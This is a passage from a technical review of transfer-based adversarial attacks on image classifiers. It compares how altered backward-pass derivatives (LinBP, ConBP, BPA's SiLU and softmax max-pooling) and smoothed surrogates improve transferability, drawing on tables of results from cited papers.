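At an ε of 0.03, ConBP leads LinBP by 28.6 points without rescaling and by 10 points with it, so about two thirds of the lead seems to come from the size of the gradient in the residual branches. In the simplified block from the previous section, LinBP changes the derivative to 1 + WᵢWᵢ₊₁, and ConBP with a β near zero changes it to 1 + ½WᵢWᵢ₊₁. ConBP therefore has some rescaling built in, because the skip connection contributes a larger share of the gradient, much as it does in the skip gradient method.

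This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-19 has no skip connections. A factor of 1/2 at every altered ReLU would therefore shrink its entire gradient equally and leave every sign unchanged, yet ConBP beat the true gradient by 17 points on this network.

ConBP's lead over LinBP also shrinks when the attacker adds the intermediate-level attack to each. At an ε of 0.03, ConBP then succeeded 68.6% of the time and LinBP 62.6%. At an ε of 0.1, the rates were 98.6% and 98.2%.

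### Why continuity is not enough

Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that a continuous derivative is sufficient to improve transfer, whether or not it is linear. LinBP and ConBP both have continuous derivatives (LinBP's is a constant), but with fifteen ReLUs altered, LinBP did much worse than the true gradient and ConBP did much better. Continuity therefore can't explain the difference between them.

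ConBP's gates still depend on the image, so a unit with a strongly positive input passes on more of the gradient than one with a strongly negative input. ConBP therefore keeps a softened version of the gates' information about the image, whereas LinBP discards nearly all of it by setting almost all the gates to 1.

Continuity also can't explain the gain, because the sigmoid is continuous at every β, even when it is nearly a step. At a β of 1,000, it rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over an interval less than 0.01 wide. Few units would have inputs in so narrow a range, so ConBP would nearly reproduce the true gradient and its poor transfer. The gain must therefore depend on how gradually the gate opens. Zhang and colleagues report results for only one β, so their experiments don't show which slope between ReLU's jump and LinBP's constant derivative gives the best transfer.

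The β they chose makes ConBP close to linear. For inputs between −1 and 1, the gate stays between 0.38 and 0.62. Their VGG-19 had batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's input and then applies a learned scale and shift, so many inputs were probably within a few units of zero. In the three-unit example, ConBP's direction is 8 degrees from LinBP's and 81 degrees from the true gradient's. For a plain stack of layers and a back-end that uses only signs, ConBP turns into LinBP as β approaches zero. The linearity hypothesis would therefore also predict ConBP's success with a few altered ReLUs. Only the results with nine or more altered ReLUs distinguish the two methods, and they favour keeping some of the non-linearity.

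Another confound is that the sigmoid is never exactly zero, so ConBP also restores gradient to closed units. Isolating the effect of smoothness would require a derivative that is zero for every negative input and rises gradually from zero for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a derivative, but a team studying defences did.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by attacking it throughout training and teaching it to classify the resulting images correctly. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that ReLU weakens this defence because its derivative changes abruptly, which gives both the attacker and the training algorithm poor gradients. They first used ReLU on the forward pass and softplus's derivative on the backward pass, as ConBP does, but with β set to 10.

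The smoothed gradient strengthened a single-step white-box attack with a budget of 4/255, lowering accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. The gradient came from the model under attack, so agreement between models can't explain the improvement. Changing ReLU's gate only near zero was enough to improve the search direction, at least for one large step.

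Xie and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the smoothed gradient and measured accuracy under a 200-step attack.

| Where training used softplus | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ReLU throughout) | 33.0% |
| Backward pass, for making the attacks | 34.5% |
| Backward pass, for updating the weights | 35.8% |
| Backward pass, for both | 36.9% |
| Forward and backward passes | 38.7% |

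Other smooth functions did even better when used in both passes. SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, did best at 42.3%.

To control for gradient passing through closed units, they used SmoothReLU, which returns zero for every negative input. For positive inputs, its derivative is αu/(1 + αu), which rises gradually from zero towards 1. The network learns α. SmoothReLU raised accuracy under attack to 40.3%, so in adversarial training smoothness helps even when closed units pass no gradient.

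A second control varied smoothness within one family of activations. ELU returns its input u when u is positive and α(exp(u) − 1) when u is negative, so its derivative is continuous only if α is 1. Raising α to 2 makes the derivative jump at zero, and this change lowered accuracy under attack by 7.9 points. The same change lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points with CELU, a variant whose derivative is continuous at every α.

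The benefit is less consistent on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU improved robustness by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but that SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. By contrast, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU performed best on the same dataset, by 0.8 or 1.13 points depending on the training data. It found no reliable advantage for smooth functions in general and concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

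These experiments measure how well a network resists attack, not how well its adversarial examples transfer, so they are mainly relevant to white-box search. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also describes stronger white-box attacks that replace ReLU with softplus, CELU or ELU in the gradient calculation. The best function depended on what other corrections the attacker made.

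Experiments on ordinary training give similar evidence. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) tests SUGAR, which trains networks with ReLU on the forward pass and another function's derivative on the backward pass. Derivatives from ELU, SELU and a modified SiLU called B-SiLU improved accuracy the most. Leaky ReLU, whose derivative is small and positive for negative inputs but still jumps at zero, gave little or no benefit. Letting some gradient through closed units was evidently not enough in these experiments. However, leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs is usually so small that the functions also differ in how much gradient they let through.

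### Surrogates that are smooth in both passes

An attacker could make the surrogate itself smooth by using softplus or a similar function in both the forward and backward passes. With softplus, the output gradient of a network with a single hidden layer, such as the three-unit example, would be exactly the vector that ConBP computes. In deeper networks, the two gradients differ because softplus changes the values that later layers receive.

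Replacing ReLU with softplus in the forward pass can change a unit's output substantially. At an input of zero, ReLU returns zero and softplus returns 0.69/β, which is 1.39 for a β of 0.5 and 0.07 for a β of 10. Adding more than one to the output of many units would probably ruin a trained classifier, so an attacker who wants gates as gradual as ConBP's has to either keep ReLU in the forward pass or retrain the network. A large β makes the replacement safer but leaves the gates close to ReLU's.

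*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an attack on the heat maps that explain a classifier's decisions. The attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which is zero in a ReLU network, and so replaces ReLU with softplus in the trained network to compute it. The resulting images were effective against the original ReLU network. The two networks are nearly identical, though, so this is only weak evidence of transfer to models that someone else trained.

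Few studies have directly compared how well attacks transfer from surrogates that differ mainly in whether their activations are smooth. Recent work on activation functions has focused on defence. For example, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compares ten functions with ReLU in adversarial training.

The clearest direct comparison is much older. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained two Inception-v3 networks with ReLU, differing in their random starting weights and the order of the training images, and a third with ELU. They then perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images on each network, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on an Inception-v4. The target's error rates were:

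| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 with ReLU, first copy | 45% | 42% |
| Inception-v3 with ReLU, second copy | 48% | 43% |
| Inception-v3 with ELU | 50% | 40% |

The ELU surrogate was slightly better with FGSM and slightly worse with I-FGSM. It differed from the two ReLU copies about as much as they differed from each other, so the smooth activation made no clear difference. These rates include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. When Kurakin and colleagues counted only the images that had fooled the surrogate, 32% of the ELU network's I-FGSM images transferred, compared with 33% and 30% for the ReLU networks.

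If the ELU had its standard α of 1, this is direct evidence that a continuous derivative is not sufficient, but weaker evidence against smoothness in general. Just below zero, ELU's derivative changes eight times as fast as ConBP's gate ever does at a β of 0.5, so the ELU surrogate may not have been smooth enough to help. The ELU network had also learned different weights, which could have offset any benefit from the activation.

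The intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) gives a more favourable result, but it changes two things at once. According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, IAA replaces ReLU with softplus and multiplies the residual branches by a constant, choosing β and the constant by an automated search. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) instead describes IAA as fine-tuning a network with softplus activations.

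In the benchmark, IAA on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 in 81.7% of cases and Inception-v3 in 55.2%, compared with 57.9% and 37.4% for MI-FGSM with the true gradient. The skip gradient method, which only scales the residual branches, scored 73.2% and 45.9%. Softplus may therefore add eight or nine percentage points to the effect of scaling, although the two methods set their scaling constants differently. IAA's advantage over the skip gradient method disappeared against two vision transformers, where IAA scored 19.5% and 30.1% and the skip gradient method scored 18.9% and 33.5%. BPA, which uses SiLU's derivative on the backward pass and also smooths max-pooling, beat IAA on every target.

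*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, which introduced IAA, attributes the attack's success to the data distribution rather than to smoothness. The paper starts from the observation that some images fool several models when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer unusually well. It hypothesizes that such images lie in low-density regions of the true data distribution, where models have learned poorly. On this account, the attacker should move images towards these regions, and softplus and the scaling constant help point the gradient there.

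Smooth activations also don't guarantee a smooth loss, so an attacker can't judge a surrogate's smoothness from its activation function alone. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, studied networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Each variant builds its curves from a different family of functions. Fourier-KAN uses sines and cosines, which have continuous derivatives of every order, yet it had the steepest loss surface of the variants they plotted, and its adversarial examples transferred worst. The team attributes this to high-frequency oscillations and other features that make the derivatives change sharply with small changes in input. The plots show the loss around a single randomly chosen example, so they offer only limited support for this explanation.

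### Smoothing the loss by training

Another approach leaves the activations unchanged and trains the surrogate to have a smoother loss. In *LRS* (Lipschitz regularized surrogate), Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023) fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks for ten epochs with a penalty. The penalty can limit the Lipschitz constant, or maximum rate of change, of either the loss or its gradient.

LRS-1 limits the loss by penalizing the size of its gradient:

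L = ℓ(x, y) + λ₁ ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖²

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss and λ₁ sets the penalty's strength. LRS-2 penalizes the loss's second derivatives (its Hessian) in the same way, so that the gradient changes slowly as the image changes. This is closer to what other researchers mean by model smoothness, which they measure by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. LRS-F combines both penalties.

Computing a full Hessian for an image would cost too much, so Wu and colleagues estimate both penalties by taking a small step. For LRS-1, they move the image by h in the direction d = sign(∇ℓ) and use

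((ℓ(x + hd, y) − ℓ(x, y)) / h)²

The step is an FGSM attack of size h, which they set to 0.01, or about 2.5/255. LRS-1 thus penalizes the surrogate for any increase in loss that a very weak FGSM attack can cause, so it is closely related to adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget. For LRS-2, they compare the gradients before and after a step in the same direction, which measures curvature along that direction only.

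After fine-tuning, the attacker runs an ordinary attack with the true gradient. Wu and colleagues tested LRS with PGD on CIFAR-10, using a DenseNet surrogate and five targets, and on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten targets and 5,000 images. The average success rates on the targets were:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 64.9% | 27.7% |
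| LRS-1 | 58.9% | 91.6% | 64.5% |
| LRS-2 | 64.2% | 93.7% | 67.6% |
| LRS-F | 68.9% | 95.5% | 69.9% |

LinBP averaged 52.7% in the same ImageNet test, so the true gradient of a smoothed surrogate, with all its closed gates, worked better than an ordinary surrogate's gradient with some of the gates ignored. Evidently, an attacker can improve the gradient without altering derivatives, and a surrogate can transfer well with ReLU in both passes. LRS takes more work, though, since it requires labelled training data and ten epochs of fine-tuning, while LinBP works on a pretrained network without further training.

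Penalizing curvature worked better than penalizing the size of the gradient in all three tests, as the smoothness explanation predicts, but the margin was only two to five points, and Wu and colleagues used different step sizes for the two penalties. The benefit held over a wide range of penalty strengths and step sizes on CIFAR-10, and it extended to other attacks. On CIFAR-10 at an ε of 4/255, LRS-F raised the average success of Admix, an attack that mixes other images into the input, from 49.4% to 80.1%.

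Wu and colleagues confirmed that the fine-tuned networks were less sensitive to their inputs. For each test image, they searched for the change that moved the network's output most relative to the size of the change, then averaged these ratios. The average fell from 977 to between 50 and 58 for the ResNet-50, and from 5.5 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the DenseNet. This measures how fast the output changes, rather than the gradient. Their only evidence on the smoothness of the loss surface is plots of it before and after fine-tuning.

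They give three reasons why such surrogates help. The first two, a smaller Lipschitz constant and a smoother loss surface, both concern the search for an adversarial image. An attack is less likely to get stuck at a sharp local peak on a smooth surface, and an image on a broad peak should still have a high loss on another model, whose loss surface is different.

Their third reason is that the fine-tuned surrogate is more robust, and images that fool a robust surrogate should also fool weaker models. As evidence of robustness, they show that PGD's images reached a lower loss on the fine-tuned DenseNet than on the original. Images made on the fine-tuned network also reached a higher loss on a ResNet-18 target than images made on the original. Later studies give little support to the idea that more robust surrogates generally transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security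 in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and tests one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. Robustness did not correlate reliably with transfer. In *RobustBlack* (2024), robust surrogates did worse than ordinary ones against an undefended ResNet-50, by an average of 35 points. They did better only against robust targets, by about 6 points.

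The surrogates in those studies had undergone full defensive training. The LRS surrogates, by contrast, were smoother than ordinary networks but not practically robust, since PGD still fooled them every time on ImageNet. This fits the search explanation better than the idea that surrogates that are harder to fool produce stronger attacks.

Evidence from image generators also links smoother surrogates to better attacks, this time without retraining. Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, studied perturbations that protect photographs from editing by Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise over many time steps, and an existing attack computes its gradients at randomly chosen steps. Chen and colleagues treated each step as a separate surrogate and used gradient size as a proxy for smoothness, because computing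 the Hessian was impractical. In two versions of Stable Diffusion, the loss had smaller gradients at the noisier steps, and restricting the attack to those steps made the perturbations substantially more effective against image variation and inpainting. The weights and activation functions were the same at every step, so they can't explain the difference, but the noisier steps may also differ in other ways that matter to an attack.

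The LRS results are similarly ambiguous, because fine-tuning changes the surrogate's weights and therefore its gradient direction. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether that direction moved closer to the targets' gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that a surrogate's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target both correlate strongly with transfer, so a smoothness penalty may improve transfer partly by increasing gradient similarity.

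## The case against zeroed gradients: replacing the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling

LinBP and ConBP use different derivatives, but both pass gradient through units that ReLU has set to zero. Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this is why such attacks transfer better. They hypothesize that the zeros in the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling block so much gradient that the gradient at the input pixels no longer accurately reflects the loss, which hurts transfer. If so, restoring gradient at max-pooling layers, which LinBP and ConBP leave unchanged, should also improve transfer.

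### Adding and removing zeros

Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the number of zeros in the backward pass of a ResNet-50. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every target classified correctly. All attacks used an ε of 8/255, and the iterative ones took ten steps of 1.6/255. Six of the nine targets were ordinary networks (Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2, DenseNet, MobileNet-v2, PNASNet and SENet). The other three were Inception-type networks adversarially trained on examples generated with several models.

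In one experiment, they deleted randomly chosen entries of the gradient between the network's second and third stages. In two others, they replaced randomly chosen zeros with ones in the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling, respectively. The table gives the average success rate of MI-FGSM on the nine targets.

| Share of entries changed | Gradient entries deleted | ReLU zeros set to 1 | Max-pooling zeros set to 1 |
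|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 26.6% | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.7% |
| 30% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| 70% | 23.9% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| 90% | 20.1% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| 100% | 1.2% | 32.3% | 26.0% |

Deleting gradient entries lowered transfer and restoring them generally raised it, consistent with the hypothesis. But deletion had little effect until nearly all the entries were gone. Deleting half of them lowered transfer by only 1.5 percentage points, and deleting 90% lowered it by less than seven.

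Random deletion also differs from what ReLU does. With the gates fixed, the backward pass is linear, so random masking adds noise and shrinks the average gradient but doesn't change its direction. ReLU zeros the same units every time for a given image, which does change the direction. The masking experiment can't show whether missing gradient or noise weakens an attack.

The ReLU experiment is more informative. Replacing each zero with a one at probability 0.5 gives closed units an average gate of 0.5, while open units keep a gate of 1. This worked as well as setting every gate to 1, so restoring gradient to closed units evidently helps even when the average gate still jumps at zero. However, gates of 0.5 and 1 are also closer to linear than gates of 0 and 1, so the linearity hypothesis predicts the same improvement.

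For max-pooling, the benefit peaked when Wang and colleagues replaced 20% to 30% of the zeros. They write that transfer stayed above the level of ordinary backpropagation at higher replacement rates, but their MI-FGSM figures fall slightly below it from 90% onward. The decline came from the ordinary targets, where average success rose from 33.5% to 37.3% at a replacement rate of 30%, then fell to 29.8% at 100%. On the three adversarially trained targets, average success rose from 13.0% to 17.7% at 30% and to 18.2% at 100%.

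Removing all the zeros did not work best, which suggests that zeros are not harmful in themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to random replacement, which ignores the size of the values in a pooling window and so gives as much gradient to a value far below the maximum as to one just below it. They designed their attack to take those sizes into account.

### The derivatives that BPA uses

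In the backward pass, the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) replaces ReLU's derivative with that of SiLU. If u is a unit's input and s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function, the gate is

gate(u) = s(u) · (1 + u · (1 − s(u)))

The gate equals 0.5 at an input of zero, where its slope is four times that of ConBP's gate with β = 0.5. For positive inputs, it rises to about 1.10 at 2.4 and then falls towards 1. For negative inputs, it reaches zero at about −1.3, falls to about −0.10 at −2.4 and then returns towards zero. Beyond about ±5, it is close to ReLU's gate.

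In the three-unit network from the earlier sections, the hidden inputs were 1.5, −0.2 and −0.5. The gates are now 1.04, 0.40 and 0.26, and the altered gradient is

1.04 × (1, 0.5) + 2 × 0.40 × (−1, 0.8) − 0.26 × (0.5, −1) ≈ (0.11, 1.42)

Both entries are positive, as in the true gradient (1, 0.5), so FGSM would produce the same perturbation from either gradient. LinBP and ConBP with a β of 0.5 both made the first entry negative. BPA comes close, and would make it negative if unit 2's input were above about −0.09. Because BPA's gate closes faster than ConBP's, an inactive unit's input must be closer to zero to change the attacker's direction.

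BPA also reduces the gradient through units that are only just open, whose gates fall from 1 to slightly more than 0.5. Truncation doesn't justify this change, but the earlier *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a reason for it. That paper identifies two defects in ReLU's derivative and calls one of them "over transmission", meaning that too much gradient gets through. For example, suppose an attacker wants to lower the output of a unit whose input is 0.05. The true derivative is 1, as if the output could fall indefinitely, but the output can fall by only 0.05 before it reaches zero.

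For max-pooling, BPA divides a window's gradient among all its values according to a softmax. The value zᵢ receives the share

exp(t · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t · zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the window and the temperature coefficient t controls how strongly the rule favours the largest value. In a window holding 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the shares are:

| Value in the window | True derivative | t = 10 | t = 1 | t = 0 |
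|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

As t grows, the shares approach the true derivative of max-pooling. When t is zero, they equal the derivative of average-pooling, which gives every value in the window an equal share. The shares always add up to 1, so the rule redistributes a window's gradient without increasing the total. Replacing zeros with ones increases the total by an amount that varies between windows.

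ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, which follows the first convolution and its ReLU. The layer's three-by-three windows overlap, so a value can belong to several of them, and BPA adds up the shares of the gradient that the value receives from each. Wang and colleagues altered the ReLUs only from the third stage onward, as in LinBP. BPA therefore still loses some of the gradient here, because the ReLU just before the pooling layer keeps its ordinary derivative and zeroes any share that the softmax gives to a value of zero.

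They set t to 10 for ResNet-50 after trying values from 0 to 15. Transfer improved as t increased and levelled off from about 10. Transfer would have to fall again at some higher t, because the rule approaches the true derivative as t grows. At a t of 10, a value 0.1 below the maximum gets 37% of the maximum's gradient, and one 0.5 below gets less than 1%. Most zero gradients in a typical window therefore stay near zero, and the benefit comes from values just below the maximum.

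Wang and colleagues also report that BPA beat ordinary MI-FGSM even at t = 0, its worst setting. The SiLU derivative probably explains this. With one pooling layer, the equal shares used at t = 0 give almost the same direction as replacing every zero with a one, and that replacement did not improve average transfer in the earlier experiment.

### How much each change contributes

Wang and colleagues ran PGD with each replacement derivative alone and with both to separate their effects. The table gives average success rates at ε = 8/255.

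| Derivatives in the backward pass | Six ordinary targets | Three adversarially trained targets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True derivatives | 22.2% | 8.4% | 17.6% |
| LinBP | 37.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| SiLU for ReLU | 39.7% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Softmax for max-pooling | 27.1% | 10.9% | 21.7% |
| Both (BPA) | 46.6% | 18.1% | 37.1% |

The SiLU derivative alone beat LinBP on every target, but only by 1.7 points on average. Adding the softmax rule raised success by another 6.1 points. Nearly four fifths of BPA's lead over LinBP in this test therefore came from applying that rule to one pooling layer.

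The truncation hypothesis's distinctive prediction was that restoring gradient at max-pooling would improve transfer, and the ablation supports it. But the softmax rule is also smoother than the true derivative. When one value in a pooling window overtakes another as the largest, the true derivative switches the whole gradient to it at once, while the softmax rule shifts the gradient gradually. The improvement could come from this smoothness as easily as from having fewer zeros.

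Which inputs receive gradient seems to matter more than the number of zeros. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the zeros in max-pooling's derivative with ones and ran PGD, average success was 17.6%, the same as with the true derivative. The softmax rule reached 21.7%. With MI-FGSM, the same random replacement had raised success by about four points. One likely reason for the difference is that MI-FGSM adds up gradients from successive steps, which would cancel much of the randomness.

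The skip gradient method also improves transfer, even though it restores no gradient. In the same test, it raised PGD's average success rate from 17.6% to 26.3%, more than the softmax rule did. Combined with BPA, it raised the rate to 44.5%. Truncation can't explain either gain, so it is at most part of the reason that altering a residual network's gradient helps.

Combining BPA with LinBP gave 42.5%, also well above BPA alone. The two attacks use different gates for the same ReLUs, and Wang and colleagues don't describe how they reconciled them. The extra success may come from LinBP's rescaling of the residual branches, which BPA lacks.

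The position of the altered ReLUs matters less for BPA than for LinBP. With MI-FGSM, changing only the last ReLU helped considerably. Altering more helped further at first, then made little difference for most targets and slightly reduced success on a few, such as PNASNet. BPA's gates, like ConBP's, still depend on the image, which may be why its success does not collapse on ResNet-50 as LinBP's does on VGG-19.

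BPA's advantage was larger at a budget of 16/255, where PGD succeeded 66.1% of the time with BPA, 55.0% with LinBP and 35.0% with the true gradient. Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class, remained difficult. After 300 steps at 8/255, the average success rates were 9.8% for BPA, 5.8% for LinBP and 1.3% for the true gradient.

One appendix table in the paper is unreliable. It reports results for BPA and its rivals combined with four attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. All the figures for two of these attacks, DIM and DA, are identical to two decimal places on all nine targets, and the BPA figures for a third, TIM, match those for DIM. Different attacks would not produce such matches, so the table is poor evidence that BPA's gains extend to transformed inputs. The ablation figures come from a separate table.

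### The relevance measure

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure directly how well a gradient reflects the loss. For a vector g, which may be the true gradient or an altered one, they define its relevance as

(L(x + h · g, y) − L(x, y)) / h

where h is a step size. This is the increase in the surrogate's loss from a step along g, divided by h. On 1,000 images with ResNet-50, the average was 149.2 for the true gradient and 240.5 for BPA's. They interpret the difference as support for the claim that truncation makes the gradient less relevant to the loss.

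The measure doesn't adjust for the length of g, however. For a very small h, relevance equals the dot product of g with the true gradient:

∇L · g = ‖∇L‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Doubling g doubles its relevance, but it changes no signs and so has no effect on FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM. In the three-unit network, the relevance for a very small step is 1.25 for the true gradient and 0.82 for BPA's. Multiplying BPA's gradient by two would raise its relevance to 1.64, above that of the true gradient, without giving the attacker any new information.

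No vector of the same length has a larger dot product with the true gradient than the true gradient itself. BPA's higher score must therefore come from a longer vector, a step too large for the small-step formula to hold, or both. The vector is probably longer, because the SiLU derivative passes gradient through many units where ReLU's derivative is zero.

A finite step would be the more interesting cause, because BPA's gradient might then better indicate how the surrogate's loss changes over the distance an attack covers. But Wang and colleagues don't give the step size they used for their figures. They also moved along the raw gradient, whereas their attacks use only its signs. Comparing vectors of equal length, or perturbations with the same cap per pixel, at several step sizes would distinguish the effect of a better direction from that of a longer vector.

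Even then, the measure would concern only the surrogate, and a target's loss doesn't always rise when the surrogate's does. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BPA fooled the surrogate slightly less often than the true gradient did but transferred much better.

### What max-pooling does to the gradient

Research on heat maps that explain a classifier's decisions provides independent evidence about max-pooling. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) investigated why gradient-based explanations perform worse than those that only observe how the output changes when parts of the image change. They found more high-frequency variation (abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels) in the gradient-based maps and traced much of it to max-pooling.

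In a ResNet-50, gradients showed a clear checkerboard pattern after passing back through max-pooling and a weaker one after average-pooling. High-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling operation between the network's blocks. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes from the operation and not from what the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the pattern. VGG-16 gave similar results, and strided convolutions had an effect comparable to that of max-pooling. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also cites pooling as the likely reason that gradient-based explanations perform poorly on convolutional networks.

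Muzellec and colleagues then tested whether the high-frequency part of the gradient carried useful information. They used the gradient to predict how a network's output would change when the input changed by various amounts. Removing the high frequencies made the predictions only slightly worse, while replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise made them much worse. Much of the gradient's fine detail was apparently irrelevant to how the output behaves.

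Attacks that use only the gradient's signs are especially sensitive to noise in the gradient, since it can determine which way they move many pixels. Smoothing the derivative of max-pooling might help by removing some of that noise, even if the zeros themselves do no harm.

But BPA transferred worst when t was 0, which is equivalent to average-pooling, so removing as much of the checkerboard as possible is not the best strategy. The attacker apparently also needs to know which values in a window are close to the maximum.

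Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, suggest why values just below the maximum matter. They also soften ReLU and max-pooling only in the backward pass, but to produce better explanations, and they interpret the softened derivative as an average over nearby inputs. A small change in the image can make the second-largest value in a window the largest. Averaged over many such changes, the true derivative gives each value a share of the gradient equal to the probability that it is the largest.

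Suppose each value in the earlier example's window varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 2.0 would then be the largest about 76% of the time, the 1.9 about 24%, and the other two almost never. These probabilities are close to BPA's shares of 0.73 and 0.27 at t = 10. The same argument applies to ReLU, where the average gate is the probability that the unit is open.

On this interpretation, zeros are harmful because they depend on which units and values were active at one exact input. Restoring gradient helps to the extent that it approximates the average gradient over a neighbourhood of that input. This would explain why random replacement at max-pooling added nothing with PGD, while the softmax rule helped. Truncation would then be one source of gradient noise rather than a separate cause of poor transfer.

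Satkiewicz and colleagues found that softening made the backward signal far more stable. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input changed slightly. On ResNet-50, it fell from 0.95 for the ordinary gradient to 0.12 for the softened version, and on VGG from 0.90 to 0.21. SmoothGrad, which averages the ordinary gradient over noisy copies of the image, reduced it only to 0.64 on ResNet-50. The researchers softened ReLU and max-pooling together, so the contribution of each can't be determined from these figures. They did not test transfer. The interpretation also depends on units varying independently around an input, which is at best approximately true.

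### Other derivatives and other layers

Later papers dispute the choice of SiLU. Wang and colleagues describe its non-monotonic derivative as an advantage, but *Propagation rectified attack* (2025) concludes that a replacement for ReLU's derivative should never be negative and should never fall as the input rises. SiLU's derivative violates both conditions. If unit 2 in the small network had an input of −2.4, BPA's gate would be −0.10, and the unit would contribute (0.2, −0.16) to the gradient. This contribution would push the unit slightly further from opening, even though opening it would raise the output.

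The 2025 paper also argues that the derivative should change appreciably near zero, which rules out LinBP's constant derivative. Its method adapts the replacement to the features in each layer. The paper reports average gains of 13.85% across ten conventional convolutional networks on ImageNet and 5.5% on CIFAR-10. But the attack also modifies features in the forward pass, so these gains don't measure the effect of a monotonic derivative alone.

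*Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (2023) extends the idea to convolutions. Its method computes each convolution normally but can send part of the gradient back through an artificial skip connection. An automated search then chooses a combination of altered backward paths across the network. The full method improved transfer considerably. If some of that gain comes from the convolutions, truncation wouldn't explain it, because a convolution doesn't set gradients to zero according to the image.

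BPA can't be used directly on a surrogate without ReLU or max-pooling, such as most vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. Wang and colleagues proposed extending BPA to transformers by altering the derivative of the softmax that attention uses. An attention block computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D), Z = AV

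Here Q, K and V are matrices computed from the patches, D is a scaling constant, and each row of A contains the weights that one patch gives to the others. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). This is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99, so very little gradient flows back through the scores when attention is concentrated. The effect resembles truncation, although the derivative never reaches zero.

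The truncation hypothesis suggests that an attacker should restore this gradient, but *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already removed it. Its Pay No Attention attack treats the attention weights A as a constant, so gradient returns only through V. Removing this gradient, which ordinary backpropagation would include, improved transfer to other transformers and to convolutional networks.

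Several later attacks on transformers also discard or weaken gradients. The 2026 benchmark includes token gradient regularization, which scales the gradient down and masks its most extreme entries, and virtual dense connection, which adds paths for the gradient during backpropagation. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, token gradient regularization averaged 61.7% and virtual dense connection 59.3% over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate itself, so adding gradient had no clear advantage over removing it.

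Other researchers have changed the attention weights themselves. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) observes that these weights are partly redundant, since randomly dropping a small number of blocks improved transfer. Its method diversifies the attention maps during the forward pass and averaged 62.1% on the same benchmark. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not soften attention because the units inside an attention block depend strongly on one another, which undermines the argument that a softened derivative approximates an average over nearby inputs.

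## The case for a better search direction: noisy gradients and convergence

A fourth explanation for the success of altered derivatives is that the true gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes over the distance an attack covers. An altered gradient that accounts for units becoming active along the way could point towards a higher loss at that distance, even though it is inaccurate for very small steps.

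### The loss along each direction

The three-unit network from the earlier sections shows this exactly. Let s be the amount by which the attacker changes each input. Along the direction given by the true gradient's signs, the output is

1.5 + 1.5s

Along LinBP's direction, it is

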